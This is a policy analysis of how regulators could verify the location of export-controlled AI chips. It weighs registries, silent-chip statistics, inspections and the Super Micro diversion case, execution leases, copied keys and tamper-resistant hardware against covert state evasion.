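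### Registering chips in the right neighbouring place

An exclusion test alone lets the program choose any permitted place close enough to the chip's true location. A registry of chip locations removes much of that choice. As IAPS describes it, the registry would hold each chip's serial number or other identifier, the company that bought it, and the place or country where it is supposed to run. The verifier could then check each chip from a landmark near its registered site. A chip registered in Kuala Lumpur but running in Kaliningrad would fail, even if a relay through Gdańsk could have fooled a landmark there.

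The program must therefore buy chips that are registered near the site where it will secretly use them. IAPS, drawing on work by Gill and colleagues, estimates that a chip has to be within several hundred kilometres of its claimed site for the deception to be reliably covert. A cluster in Kaliningrad would need a buyer in northern Poland or Lithuania, so the usual smuggling route through Malaysia would not suit it. A cluster in Qingdao would need a buyer in South Korea. IAPS thinks that combining timing checks with a registry would make large-scale evasion impractical for most organisations other than states. A covert program has a state's resources, but it would still have to find enough buyers in a small area without attracting attention.

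That gives inspectors a much shorter list of places to watch. Thousands of advanced chips registered in one border city would stand out, and the registered building would have to look capable of housing them. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector can spot a problem without exact serial numbers, because a site too small for the chips it supposedly holds is strong evidence of a violation. Commerce could also require on-site audits in these cities instead of relying on timing, since the June 2026 amendment allows its requirements to vary by region.

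With a registry, BIS could also pick chips at random for the return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose, and give owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. That deadline would hinder this program less than one in Shenzhen, because Gdańsk and Kaliningrad are only a few hours apart by road. But the chip would still have to cross an external border of the European Union for each request.

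A registry also depends on accurate entries. BIS's licence and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has on site now, and its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald want a registry to include chips that foreign companies resell across borders, but doubt that every government and reseller would cooperate. If an owner could change a chip's registered location by filing a form, a program could buy chips in Malaysia and then re-register them in Poland. But each change would leave a record, and BIS would have reason to send someone to count the chips if a batch were re-registered closer to a restricted border.

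## Chips that never answer, offline clusters and the Super Micro case

A covert program can run its chips without letting them answer landmarks, instead of faking their location. The time limit then doesn't matter because the landmark has no reply to time, so the program needs no permitted site near the border and no private fibre. The verifier sees only that an expected reply never came, and has to decide what that means.

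### Why a chip can stay offline

Chips training a large AI model communicate constantly, but nearly all of that traffic stays on the data centre's local network. The operator can bring in the training data and software on drives and take the finished model out the same way. Working offline is inconvenient, because engineers have to install updates by hand and nobody can use the chips from elsewhere. A company that rents out chips couldn't work like this, but a state-backed program that wants them for its own use could.

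The operator can block the landmark's messages and leave other traffic alone, without disconnecting the whole building, because every challenge reaches the chip through a server and a network that the operator controls. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald outline, BIS periodically asks exporters or end users to start the check, so an uncooperative owner can avoid it by ignoring the request.

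Legitimate chips also can't respond while they sit without power in a shipping container or warehouse, and smugglers often take chips at that stage. In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years, as Rajaraman and colleagues recount. Chips that travel this way may never run outside China.

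### The Super Micro case

The best-documented case of chips that were supposedly in storage is the prosecution of three men linked to Super Micro, the California server maker. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. It names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

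The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a Southeast Asian firm, which it calls Company-1, ordered servers and claimed that it would use them itself. Prosecutors say Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The servers contained Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

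Prosecutors put the value of servers diverted over a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025 at $510 million at least. News reports often give $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled servers, but prosecutors say that is roughly what Company-1 spent on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that the defendants responded by setting out thousands of non-working dummy servers where Company-1 supposedly kept the real ones. Super Micro's auditors inspected a warehouse of them in August 2025, and some of the same dummies were displayed again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspectors came, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and surveillance cameras filmed them.

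According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment accuses Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it bought. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

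Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the court had moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

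Super Micro is not a defendant. In August it said that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. It has received a grand jury subpoena about its compliance programme and internal controls, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*.

### What a signed check would have shown

A remote timing check of the warehouse in August 2025 would have received no reply. The dummies had no working chips, and the real servers were in China, where their new owners had good reason to keep them from contacting a landmark. But genuine servers stored in boxes would not have replied either, so the lack of a reply would have been consistent with Company-1's claim that it was storing the equipment.

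An inspector on site could have settled the matter quickly by choosing a few boxes, having someone plug in the servers and asking each chip to sign a new random number, which a replica cannot do because it has no key. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and check its labels for signs of tampering. They suggest using serial numbers only for screening, because an owner can forge them, and relying on a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip for confirmation.

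The signature would need to go directly to somebody outside the warehouse, because a "friendly" auditor's report that the servers passed is no better evidence than the stickers. BIS or the manufacturer's compliance staff could choose the boxes and send the random numbers remotely, so that the person on site would only plug in the machines.

A better-prepared program could connect a replica to a real chip in China, which would produce a valid signature. The inspector can counter this by bringing a landmark into the building and running the same timing check. A server on the next table should answer within a few milliseconds, while a relay over a distance such as Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen adds at least 25 milliseconds. No internet route lies between the inspector and the server, so the time limit can be very tight.

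A deadline for each chip's first reply could have alerted BIS to a problem without a visit. If BIS had required every chip to answer a landmark within 90 days of delivery, the servers that Company-1 received in mid-May 2025 would have missed the deadline in mid-August, around the time of the company's audit and four months before the Commerce inspection. Company-1 could have said that it was still waiting for data-centre space. But AI servers lose value quickly, and a buyer that keeps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in boxes while ordering more would need to explain why.

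By then the servers from that spring would already have been in China, so the deadline would have helped mainly by stopping later orders. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023 and Company-1 made its purchases in 2024 and 2025. If the early servers also went to China, their failure to respond to location checks could have led Super Micro to halt sales before the $510 million of shipments.

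A separate case in Taiwan shows why it is useful to have a check that doesn't depend on company staff. In August 2026 prosecutors there charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over exports of servers with B300 chips. According to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 servers reached China, of which 50 went through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan.

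Staff were supposed to visit any customer buying more than eight high-end servers, and the Japanese shipment was exactly eight. AP does not report that the defendants chose the number to avoid a visit. Prosecutors say the Nvidia manager was the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. Even an insider who can approve a false customer can't produce a signed reply from a missing chip.

### Counting the silent chips

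One silent chip is very weak evidence of diversion, since it may be broken or awaiting installation. A large group of silent chips is much stronger evidence, provided the verifier knows how many legitimately held chips would be silent anyway.

Take a registry of 10,000 chips, of which a covert program has diverted 1,000 and taken them offline. The other 9,000 belong to honest owners. The verifier counts as silent any chip that has not given a valid reply for a month. If *D* is the number of diverted chips, *H* the number of honest ones and *q* the share of honest chips that are silent, then

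share of silent chips that are diverted = *D* / (*D* + *H* × *q*)

Hardware failures contribute little to *q*. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. That is only about five chips a year, so the rate could easily be off by a factor of two. At that rate, about 40 of 9,000 honest chips would fail each year, and all 40 would be on the silent list after a year if their owners never reported the replacements.

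The other rates in the table are assumptions. They allow for 1% of honest chips being in storage or disconnected for a long time, and then for 10% or 30% being in data centres that their owners keep off the internet, as a military contractor or a bank might do to protect its data.

| Why honest chips are silent | Share of honest chips | Honest silent chips | All silent chips | Diverted share of silent chips |
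|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 0.45% | 40 | 1,040 | 96% |
| Failures, storage and long outages | 1.45% | 130 | 1,130 | 88% |
| The same, plus 10% in isolated data centres | 11.45% | 1,030 | 2,030 | 49% |
| The same, plus 30% in isolated data centres | 31.45% | 2,830 | 3,830 | 26% |

If no data centres were isolated, the diverted chips would stand out. The honest total of 130 silent chips would vary by chance by perhaps 20 either way, while diversion would add 1,000. Even if failures were ten times as common as in the study, about 70% of the silent chips would still be diverted.

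Isolated data centres weaken silence as evidence of diversion much more than failures do. If about 11% of honest chips are silent, a silent chip is as likely to be honest as diverted. There seems to be no published figure for how many export-controlled chips abroad run in isolation, so a regulator would have to find this out before relying on silence.

#### When the group stands out

New chips take time to install, so diverted chips are hard to pick out at first. Suppose all 10,000 chips arrive on the same day and honest owners connect half of their remaining chips every 30 days. After 30 days, 4,500 of the honest owners' chips are still silent, and fewer than one in five silent chips is diverted. After 90 days, the honest owners have 1,125 silent chips, about as many as were diverted. After 180 days, they have about 140, and seven in eight silent chips are diverted.

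Under these assumptions, the Super Micro servers shipped in spring 2025 would have been only mildly suspicious at the August audit. By the December inspection, seven months after the last of those shipments, a chip that had never replied would very probably have been diverted. The installation rate is invented, but BIS could measure the real one from when ordinary customers' chips first reply.

#### Where the silence is

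The verifier can also group the silent chips by owner. Suppose the 10,000 chips are at 100 registered sites with 100 chips each, and the program diverted every chip from ten of the sites. An ordinary connected site should have one or two silent chips. A site where all 100 are silent is either isolated or empty.

If 10% of the honest sites are isolated, the verifier has 19 completely silent sites to investigate, and ten of them are fronts. About half the silent chips belong to honest owners, as in the third row of the table, but inspectors can visit 19 sites much more easily than 100. The list is even shorter if honest owners declare isolated sites in advance and agree to visits.

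The program could instead take a few chips from each site to blend in with normal failures. Taking ten from each of the 100 sites would not work, because ten silent chips is several times the usual number. Taking two from each would be hard to notice, but diverting 1,000 chips would then require 500 cooperative sites with 50,000 chips in total.

All this assumes that the registry lists the diverted chips. The gaming cards and US-bought chips that the Chip Security Act exempts might never appear as missing. The California business owner arrested in October 2026, for instance, allegedly shipped servers containing RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards as well as A100 and H100 chips.

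### Inspecting silent sites and recalling chips

Finding a suspicious group helps only if someone then checks it, and BIS has few people to do so. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect that to close the gap entirely. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, which it does not yet do. The alleged use of a "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case is a good reason for BIS, rather than the chip's owner, to choose the auditor.

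The case also supports surprise inspections. Sun and his colleague allegedly prepared the dummies in advance, which they could do because they knew the Commerce inspection was coming. Commerce could make its audits under the Chip Security Act unannounced.

Inspectors also need a list to check against. BIS already requires Data Center Validated End Users, a category of approved foreign data centres, to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the record-keeping duty to other owners. This would suit isolated data centres, since an owner whose chips can't connect to a landmark can still keep a list and let inspectors in.

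Nuclear inspections offer a possible model for monitoring chips in storage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material between visits with cameras in tamper-evident housings. Another system combines cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around guarded items. A warehouse holding thousands of boxed servers could use something similar, and a covert program would then have to fool both systems while it removed the boxes. The IAEA's early safeguards concentrated on declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program before the early 1990s. Similarly, visits to a registered site can reveal that chips are missing, but not where they went.

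#### Random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS recall randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy at short notice, instead of sending inspectors to them. Owners would have to use an established shipping company, which would make it harder to hide that a chip was sent from another country.

A small number of requests can expose a large diversion. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips are gone, each random request has a 10% chance of naming a missing one. After *n* requests, the chance of naming at least one is

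1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>

Ten requests give a 65% chance of picking at least one diverted chip, 22 give 90% and 44 give 99%. If BIS draws only from the silent chips and about half of them are diverted, seven requests give a 99% chance.

One failed request doesn't prove smuggling, since the chip may have broken. At the measured replacement rate, there is roughly an 18% chance that at least one of 44 requests to honest owners would be for a chip replaced in the past year. Owners could avoid most of these false alarms by reporting replacements as they make them. Several failures at the same site would be much harder to explain.

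The burden on owners seems modest. Data centres already replace broken chips, about nine a year for every 2,000 at the measured rate, and BIS could lend a replacement while it examined the original. An isolated site doing secret work might object more strongly because its security rules may forbid equipment from leaving the building, so an on-site inspection would suit it better.

The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia to limit the cost. Staff should also power up each returned chip and have it sign a random number. The signature takes only seconds, and a visual check alone would have the same weakness as the Super Micro inspections.

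### Chips that stop without fresh permission

Inspections and return requests come after a chip has moved, and the new owner can use it while the investigation continues. A different approach lets a chip run only if it has recent permission, so a covert program that keeps its chips from answering would lose the use of them.

James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute has proposed a version called offline licensing. A regulator issues a signed licence that lets a particular chip do a limited amount of computing. When the chip has used up the licence, it stops until the owner supplies another. The owner can deliver the licence without connecting the chip to the internet, so an honest operator of an isolated data centre could comply.

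A licence does not show where the chip is. A front company in Malaysia could request licences for chips in Shenzhen and forward them there. But it would have to keep requesting new ones, and the regulator could refuse until the company had shown some of the chips to an inspector. Company-1 could keep its alleged secret by staging a warehouse on two known occasions. Under a licensing system, the servers in China would have stopped working unless the company passed a check every time the licences ran out.

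#### Execution leases in 5G CATS

5G CATS, the radio-based design from Texas A&M, makes a chip's permission to compute depend on a location check. Each time the chip's timed reply passes, the verifier sends it a signed "execution lease" with an expiry time, and a circuit on the chip allows computing only while the lease is valid. If the replies arrive too late, the chip gets no new lease. If the owner blocks the radio signal, the old lease expires and the chip stops, so an owner can no longer use a smuggled chip by keeping it offline.

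The lease is a milder replacement for the permanent lock in PowerCATS, where a chip that fails the check overwrites the key it needs to load its start-up code. In the simulated checks, that lock would have disabled about half the honest chips, whereas with leases no honest chip stopped for longer than one check. The separate rule for spotting relays flags a chip after nine failures. It flagged none of the 20 honest chips, since none failed more than four times.

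Rajaraman and colleagues got these results by applying the rules to recorded timings, without running the lease system. They set the time limit using the same timings they tested the rules on, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new data.

Stopping a chip until its next check can seriously disrupt a large training run, because the chips depend on one another's results. Suppose a run uses 1,000 chips and pauses whenever one of them stops. If each honest chip fails one check in a thousand, independently of the others, at least one will fail in about 63% of rounds of checks. If leases last only until the next check, most rounds would therefore interrupt the run.

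A longer lease solves this. If the lease covers two checks, a chip stops only after failing twice in a row, which happens about once in a million checks. The chance that any of the 1,000 chips stops at a given check falls to about 0.1%. A lease that covers three checks lowers it to about one in a million. Rajaraman and colleagues leave the lease length to whoever runs the system.

Longer leases also protect owners against outages that affect every chip at once. If the verifier's server or the site's radio cell fails for a day, one-hour leases would stop the whole data centre but one-week leases wouldn't. But a smuggler can use a chip until its lease runs out. A chip that takes ten days to reach China could work there for up to 20 days on a 30-day lease, whereas a one-day lease would expire on the way.

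#### The objection from honest owners

The most serious objection to these designs is that they give somebody the power to stop other people's computers. A mistake by the regulator could halt a hospital's or a bank's systems, and an attacker who took over the licensing server could halt every chip that depends on it. A foreign government might also worry that Washington would withhold licences in a dispute unrelated to smuggling. Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches because of similar concerns about trust.

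Leases reduce the harm from technical errors, because a chip that stops by mistake starts again after its next successful check. Longer leases also give a regulator time to repair a fault. Leases don't resolve the political objection, because a government can still stop a chip later by declining to renew its lease. Offline licensing has the same problem. Owners of isolated data centres may also refuse 5G CATS because it requires a radio transmitter inside the chip package.

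The Chip Security Act is mostly consistent with the objectors' position. A lease or licence that stops a chip appears to fall clearly within its clause on kill switches, so the Act would not direct Commerce to require one. This is true even of offline licensing, which existing chips could perhaps support through a firmware update.

Commerce could still encourage manufacturers to add such a feature, for example by offering easier export licences for chips that need regular permission to run. Buyers of these chips would know about the restriction in advance, which meets part of the objection, but a front company would choose chips without it wherever it could.

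For exports under the Act as drafted, regulators would have to treat a chip's failure to answer as a lead to investigate. This can work well where most owners are connected, the registry is accurate and BIS has enough inspectors to check the silent sites. It works badly if Commerce exempts isolated data centres without visiting them, because a front company could then claim that its empty warehouse is one. With leases, regulators would not need to interpret a missing answer, as long as the program could not alter the chip to run without a lease.

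## Altered firmware and copied keys

Location checks and execution leases both depend on the chip working as its manufacturer designed it. A covert program that has the chip in its own laboratory can try to change that by altering the chip's firmware or copying its secret key into another device.

Copying the key is the more direct threat, because the check locates whatever device holds the key. Suppose a program runs a chip in Shenzhen and puts a copy of the chip's key in a computer at the registered site in Kuala Lumpur. The computer can sign every new challenge, and a landmark in the city gets the reply in under a millisecond. A relay to Shenzhen would take at least 25.4 milliseconds longer, but the copy adds no delay, so it passes even the strictest time limit. The program also doesn't need a registered site close to the chip, which a short relay through Gdańsk would require. The real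 chip can stay offline without counting as silent, because the copy replies on schedule.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting a chip's key as the main security issue in checking its location. O'Gara and colleagues likewise say that location verification works only if the chips' owners cannot read the keys.

Altered firmware alone is less useful than a copied key, because it can't shorten the time a signal takes to reach Shenzhen. But the firmware could leak a key. Some designs use a temporary key for the timed step, and a computer in Kuala Lumpur that obtained this key could answer in the chip's place. These designs have to protect the temporary key as carefully as the chip's long-term key.

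Firmware matters more for licences and leases. O'Gara and colleagues point out that someone who tampers with the meter that counts a chip's work, or bypasses the part that limits that work, can keep using the chip beyond what its licence allows.

### How a chip protects its key and firmware

The first protection is a secure processor, a small separate computer inside the chip that signs messages with a key it does not share with the rest of the chip. IAPS thinks a firmware update could probably add the location check to the security modules in existing chips. James Petrie told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the silicon die, where it is "very small and difficult to remove".

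The manufacturer signs each version of the firmware, and a feature called secure boot checks the signature whenever the device starts. An altered version has no valid signature, so the device won't run it. Secure boot is common on personal computers. CNAS (2024) describes Apple's Secure Enclave, which lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on iPhones and MacBooks, as highly reliable.

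A valid signature shows who released the firmware, but the firmware may still have flaws. If the manufacturer fixes a weakness from version 5 in version 6, version 5 still has a valid signature, and an owner might reload it to bring the weakness back. A chip can prevent this by recording the newest version it has run in a counter that only goes up, and refusing any older version. O'Gara and colleagues apply the same idea to operating licences, so that a chip would reject any licence numbered lower than the last one it used.

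The counter doesn't help if the chip has never received version 6, so a chip that stays offline in Shenzhen could run version 5 for years. In the design that CNAS sketched in January 2024, a security module stops the chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and up to date and, where the rules require one, it has a current licence. This works offline only with the licence, because the chip has no other way to learn that a newer version exists.

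If a chip relies on a single module, an attacker has only one target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading the licence check over about a thousand small circuits on each chip, so an attacker who disabled one would still have to deal with the others. Each circuit generates its own random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, which prevents old licences from being reused.

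### How well the protections resist the chip's owner

Chip makers mostly built these features to protect a chip's owner from outsiders, such as other customers of the same cloud company. In a location check, the owner may be the attacker and can keep the chip in a laboratory for as long as the attack takes. CNAS says commercial versions of these features typically aren't designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Tee and Happel, citing an Nvidia white paper, say the same of Confidential Computing, the Nvidia feature that includes the chip's attestation keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

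*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that the secure areas of processors used in blockchain applications are vulnerable to physical attack, and attackers have got past even some of the hardened versions in smartphones.

By contrast, ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls the key in an advanced chip "unextractable". GeoComply sells location-checking technology. The word fairly describes what the designers intended, but the independent assessments don't support the claim that a state couldn't extract the key. Petrie's comment about the key's size is more careful, and AI Frontiers adds that removing the key would take highly specialised tools, though this might not deter a motivated attacker.

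Physical attacks on chips could become easier or harder. O'Gara and colleagues report that equipment for examining and modifying chips is becoming cheaper and more widely available, partly because chip makers need it to study faults in their own products. But newer chips have smaller features and more layers, which makes individual security circuits harder to find and reach. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to test the existing protections on AI chips before anyone relies on them, because a location check would give attackers a much stronger reason to break them.

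### Several devices can imitate one position

More landmarks and better clocks cannot make up for a copied key. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that no exchange of timed messages can securely establish a position under standard assumptions, because several cooperating cheating devices can always imitate one honest device at a place where none of them is.

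Bluhm, Christandl and Speelman (2021), in *A single-qubit position verification protocol that is secure against multi-qubit attacks*, explain the attack using two landmarks and a device halfway between them. Suppose the landmarks are 1,000 km apart on a straight fibre. Each sends a random number, and the device must combine the two and send the result to both landmarks. A single cheating device 400 km from the first landmark can answer the first landmark in time, but it receives the second landmark's number late, and its reply to the second landmark arrives 1 millisecond after the deadline. Two cheating devices, one on each side of the claimed position, can meet both deadlines.

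| Time | Honest device at 500 km | Two cheats, at 400 km and 600 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Both landmarks send their numbers | Both landmarks send their numbers |
| 2 ms | | Each cheat receives the nearer landmark's number, keeps a copy and forwards it to the other |
| 2.5 ms | The device receives both numbers and replies | |
| 3 ms | | Each cheat now has both numbers and replies to the nearer landmark |
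| 5 ms | Both landmarks receive the answer | Both landmarks receive the answer |

The landmarks get the same answers at the same moment in both cases, so a more exact clock would not reveal a difference. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) adds that the result holds even if the cheaters have too little computing power to break encryption, because the attack requires only copying and forwarding.

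The impossibility theorem applies to devices identified only by their position. A chip also has a key, so the location check can still work. An accomplice without the key can forward a challenge but can't sign it, so the challenge still has to travel to the chip, which takes time. If each accomplice has a copy of the key, the signature no longer distinguishes the chip from the accomplices, and the theorem applies again. A covert program would rarely need several accomplices, because it could put one copy of the key at the registered site.

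*Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data* (Kent, 2010) shows how much a protected secret helps location verification. In its scheme, two stations each send a random bit to a tag, the device whose location they want to confirm. Together the two bits select one of four secret bits, which the tag sends to both stations. A cheat who moves the tag must either let a reply arrive late or guess one of the stations' bits in advance. Each guess has a 50% chance of producing a wrong answer, so a cheat who guesses every time has about one chance in a million of surviving 20 rounds. Kent uses quantum communication to keep renewing the secret bits. A chip doesn't need this, because it can sign any number of challenges with one key as long as nobody can forge its signatures.

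Kent has to assume that the adversary cannot read the tag's secret, and he calls whether that is justified in a given setting "a significant empirical question". The other known ways around the theorem are less practical for data centres. Chandran and colleagues' protocol is secure if adversaries can't store everything the landmarks send, an assumption that Buhrman and colleagues consider relatively hard to justify in practice. Quantum signals can't be copied, but adversaries who share enough entangled particles beforehand can still defeat the check. Bluhm and colleagues made that attack much harder with a protocol in which adversaries need more quantum storage as the landmarks send longer non-quantum messages. Existing AI chips can't receive quantum signals, so verifying their location depends on keeping the key inside the chip.

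### Identifying a chip without a stored key

In May 2026 Tee and Happel proposed identifying a chip by its manufacturing differences instead of a key. No two chips are exactly alike, and software can measure some of the differences. Their test makes the chip's processing units race to update a shared counter over many rounds. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, so the recorded order serves as a fingerprint.

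To register a chip before it is sold, someone runs the test on it with many random starting numbers, called seeds, and stores the results. Each seed produces a different fingerprint. To check the chip later, a server sends a seed it has not used before, times the reply and compares the fingerprint with the one stored for that seed.

Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the test ten times per chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the registered record and matched each of the other two against the records of all 24 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, hence their claim of "up to 100%" accuracy.

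The confidence interval for that 100% extends down to 98.5%, so the results are consistent with one error in every 67 checks. At that rate, checking 100,000 chips once a day would produce 1,500 errors daily. A larger population is also likely to contain chips that resemble one another more closely than any two of these 24. Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip as the number of chips grows.

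#### The time the test takes

Timing is a harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the time limit has to include all of it. If a program could make the test run 1% faster than the verifier expected, it would gain 29 milliseconds, more than enough to hide the relay from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. To limit the hidden distance to 100 km, the verifier would have to know the shortest possible running time to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03%. Key-based checks avoid this by using a temporary key for the timed reply, but doing the same here would again leave the chip with a key to protect.

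Registration would also take time. Checking a chip once a day for five years uses 1,825 seeds. With eight registered runs per seed, as in the experiment, testing would occupy each chip for nearly 12 hours before sale. Weekly checks would cut this to under two hours. Chips already in use would also need to be registered when the verifier was sure which chip it was measuring, for example during an inspection.

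#### What remains untested

Tee and Happel haven't shown that a fingerprint survives shipping, repeated restarts, temperature changes or years of use. If it drifts, genuine chips will fail the check. They suggest correcting for the drift or recording each chip under several conditions, which would lengthen registration further.

Tee and Happel also haven't shown that a fingerprint is hard to imitate. The scheme fails if a program can study a chip closely enough to predict its answers. They developed the test by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of how the chip works internally. They propose creating many different tests, so that an attacker who had learned to imitate the known ones would still have to worry about new ones. But someone would have to register each chip for the new tests too.

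The verifier would also have to keep the stored fingerprints secret, since anyone who had them could answer for the chips. This is easier than protecting a key in the owner's hands, because the verifier can keep the records in its own secure building. For now, fingerprints look more useful as a second check during an inspection, when nobody needs to time the reply to the millisecond.

### Packaging that detects tampering

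Chip makers could instead make the key harder to reach. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that security has to extend into the hardware, because otherwise there are many cheap ways to undermine a monitoring system. O'Gara and colleagues define several levels of protection, each of which would affect a copied key differently.

| Protection | Definition | Effect on copying a key |
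|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | An inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has tampered with the device | Exposes the copying only if an inspector gets to see the chip |
| Tamper-resistant | Tampering costs more than some attackers can afford | Deters a reseller, but perhaps not a state |
| Tamper-proof | Tampering is beyond the abilities and budget of every relevant attacker | The key stays in the chip |
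| Tamper-respondent | The device reacts to tampering, for example by deleting its keys | The key is gone before anyone can copy it |

Some commercial security devices already erase their keys when someone opens them. Doing the same for AI chips is difficult because they draw hundreds of watts, and a sealed enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. A sealed enclosure also makes repairs harder, and in a cluster of thousands of chips, even a rare false alarm could interrupt a training run.

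An enclosure that depends on electronic sensors also needs power, which chips in a shipping container don't have. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering the chips during shipping, as shippers do for refrigerated goods, or fitting backup batteries. In another approach, each time the device starts, it works out its key from physical properties of the enclosure that differ between units because of manufacturing. Opening the enclosure changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce the key, even if it had no power when the enclosure was opened.

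#### How long these designs would take

CNAS estimates that leading firms could close the gaps in current chips with 18 months to four years of work. It proposes starting with firmware updates, then moving to tamper-evident chips, which may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and later to chips that are close to tamper-proof.

A design called the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) adds a secure processor alongside the AI chip. The processor can record the contents of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip connects to, and it sits in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and that manufacturers could then fit it to existing chips. Retrofitting would help with chips that honest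 owners are willing to hand over, but not with chips that have already reached Shenzhen.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists secure areas on chips, small add-on chips that monitor memory traffic, and tamper-proof enclosures among the current proposals for verifying how people use AI chips. Its own method records the data entering and leaving a cluster and deliberately does not address undeclared chips. A covert program's chips would be undeclared, so protection has to be in place before the chips leave the factory.

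If work on CNAS's design began in December 2026, it would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. The Chip Security Act would not require such hardware, so manufacturers would have to add it by choice. They might do so in return for easier export licences, which CNAS recommends tying to a chip's security features.

### Why this suits a state more than a reseller

Extracting a key takes specialists, equipment and chips to practise on. A smuggling distributor has little reason to attempt it, because it earns its money on the sale and may no longer exist by the time the chips fail a location check.

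A state program has more to gain, because it wants to use the chips for years and perhaps keep buying through the same company. It can also spread the cost of research over thousands of chips. But each chip has its own key, so a program hiding 10,000 chips in this way must get 10,000 keys without destroying the chips, which it still needs for computing. A firmware flaw that exposes keys would be more useful, because it could work on every chip running that version. Manufacturers can fix firmware flaws in later versions, but a weakness in the hardware may last for the life of the chip.

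The attackers' research also goes out of date. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip makers release new generations about every two years. If each generation fixes the weaknesses of the last, attackers have to start again. They add that more varied designs would limit a successful attack to a fraction of all chips. Such changes protect later exports, but a program that has already extracted the keys from 10,000 chips can keep using them for the life of those chips.

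### One key in two places

A copied key leaves little evidence in the timing, but it gives two devices the same identity. If landmarks in Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong ran checks a minute apart, and each received a reply signed with the same key within a millisecond of sending its challenge, two devices must have answered, because nobody can move a chip 2,500 km in a minute. Such a pair of replies is much stronger evidence than a slow reply, which could come from a congested line, or a silent chip, which could be broken. A duplicate serial number is weaker evidence than a duplicate key, since a software bug once produced duplicate serial numbers in Nvidia's monitoring service.

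The program can avoid this by keeping the original chip offline, as it probably would anyway. The duplicate would then be discovered only if someone connected the original by mistake, investigators seized it, or an insider supplied its signed reply. A registry would let investigators compare the original with the chip still responding from Malaysia.

Inspections remain the best way to look for copies, but inspectors have to test equipment differently. In the Super Micro warehouse, a request to sign a random number would have exposed dummies without keys, but a replica with a copied key would pass, even with a landmark in the same room. Inspectors could also have all the machines at the site run, at the same time, a calculation that only a real chip could finish in the time allowed. A small computer holding a thousand keys could sign for a thousand chips but couldn't run all their calculations.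 Random return requests would work too, as long as embassy staff tested each chip in the same way.

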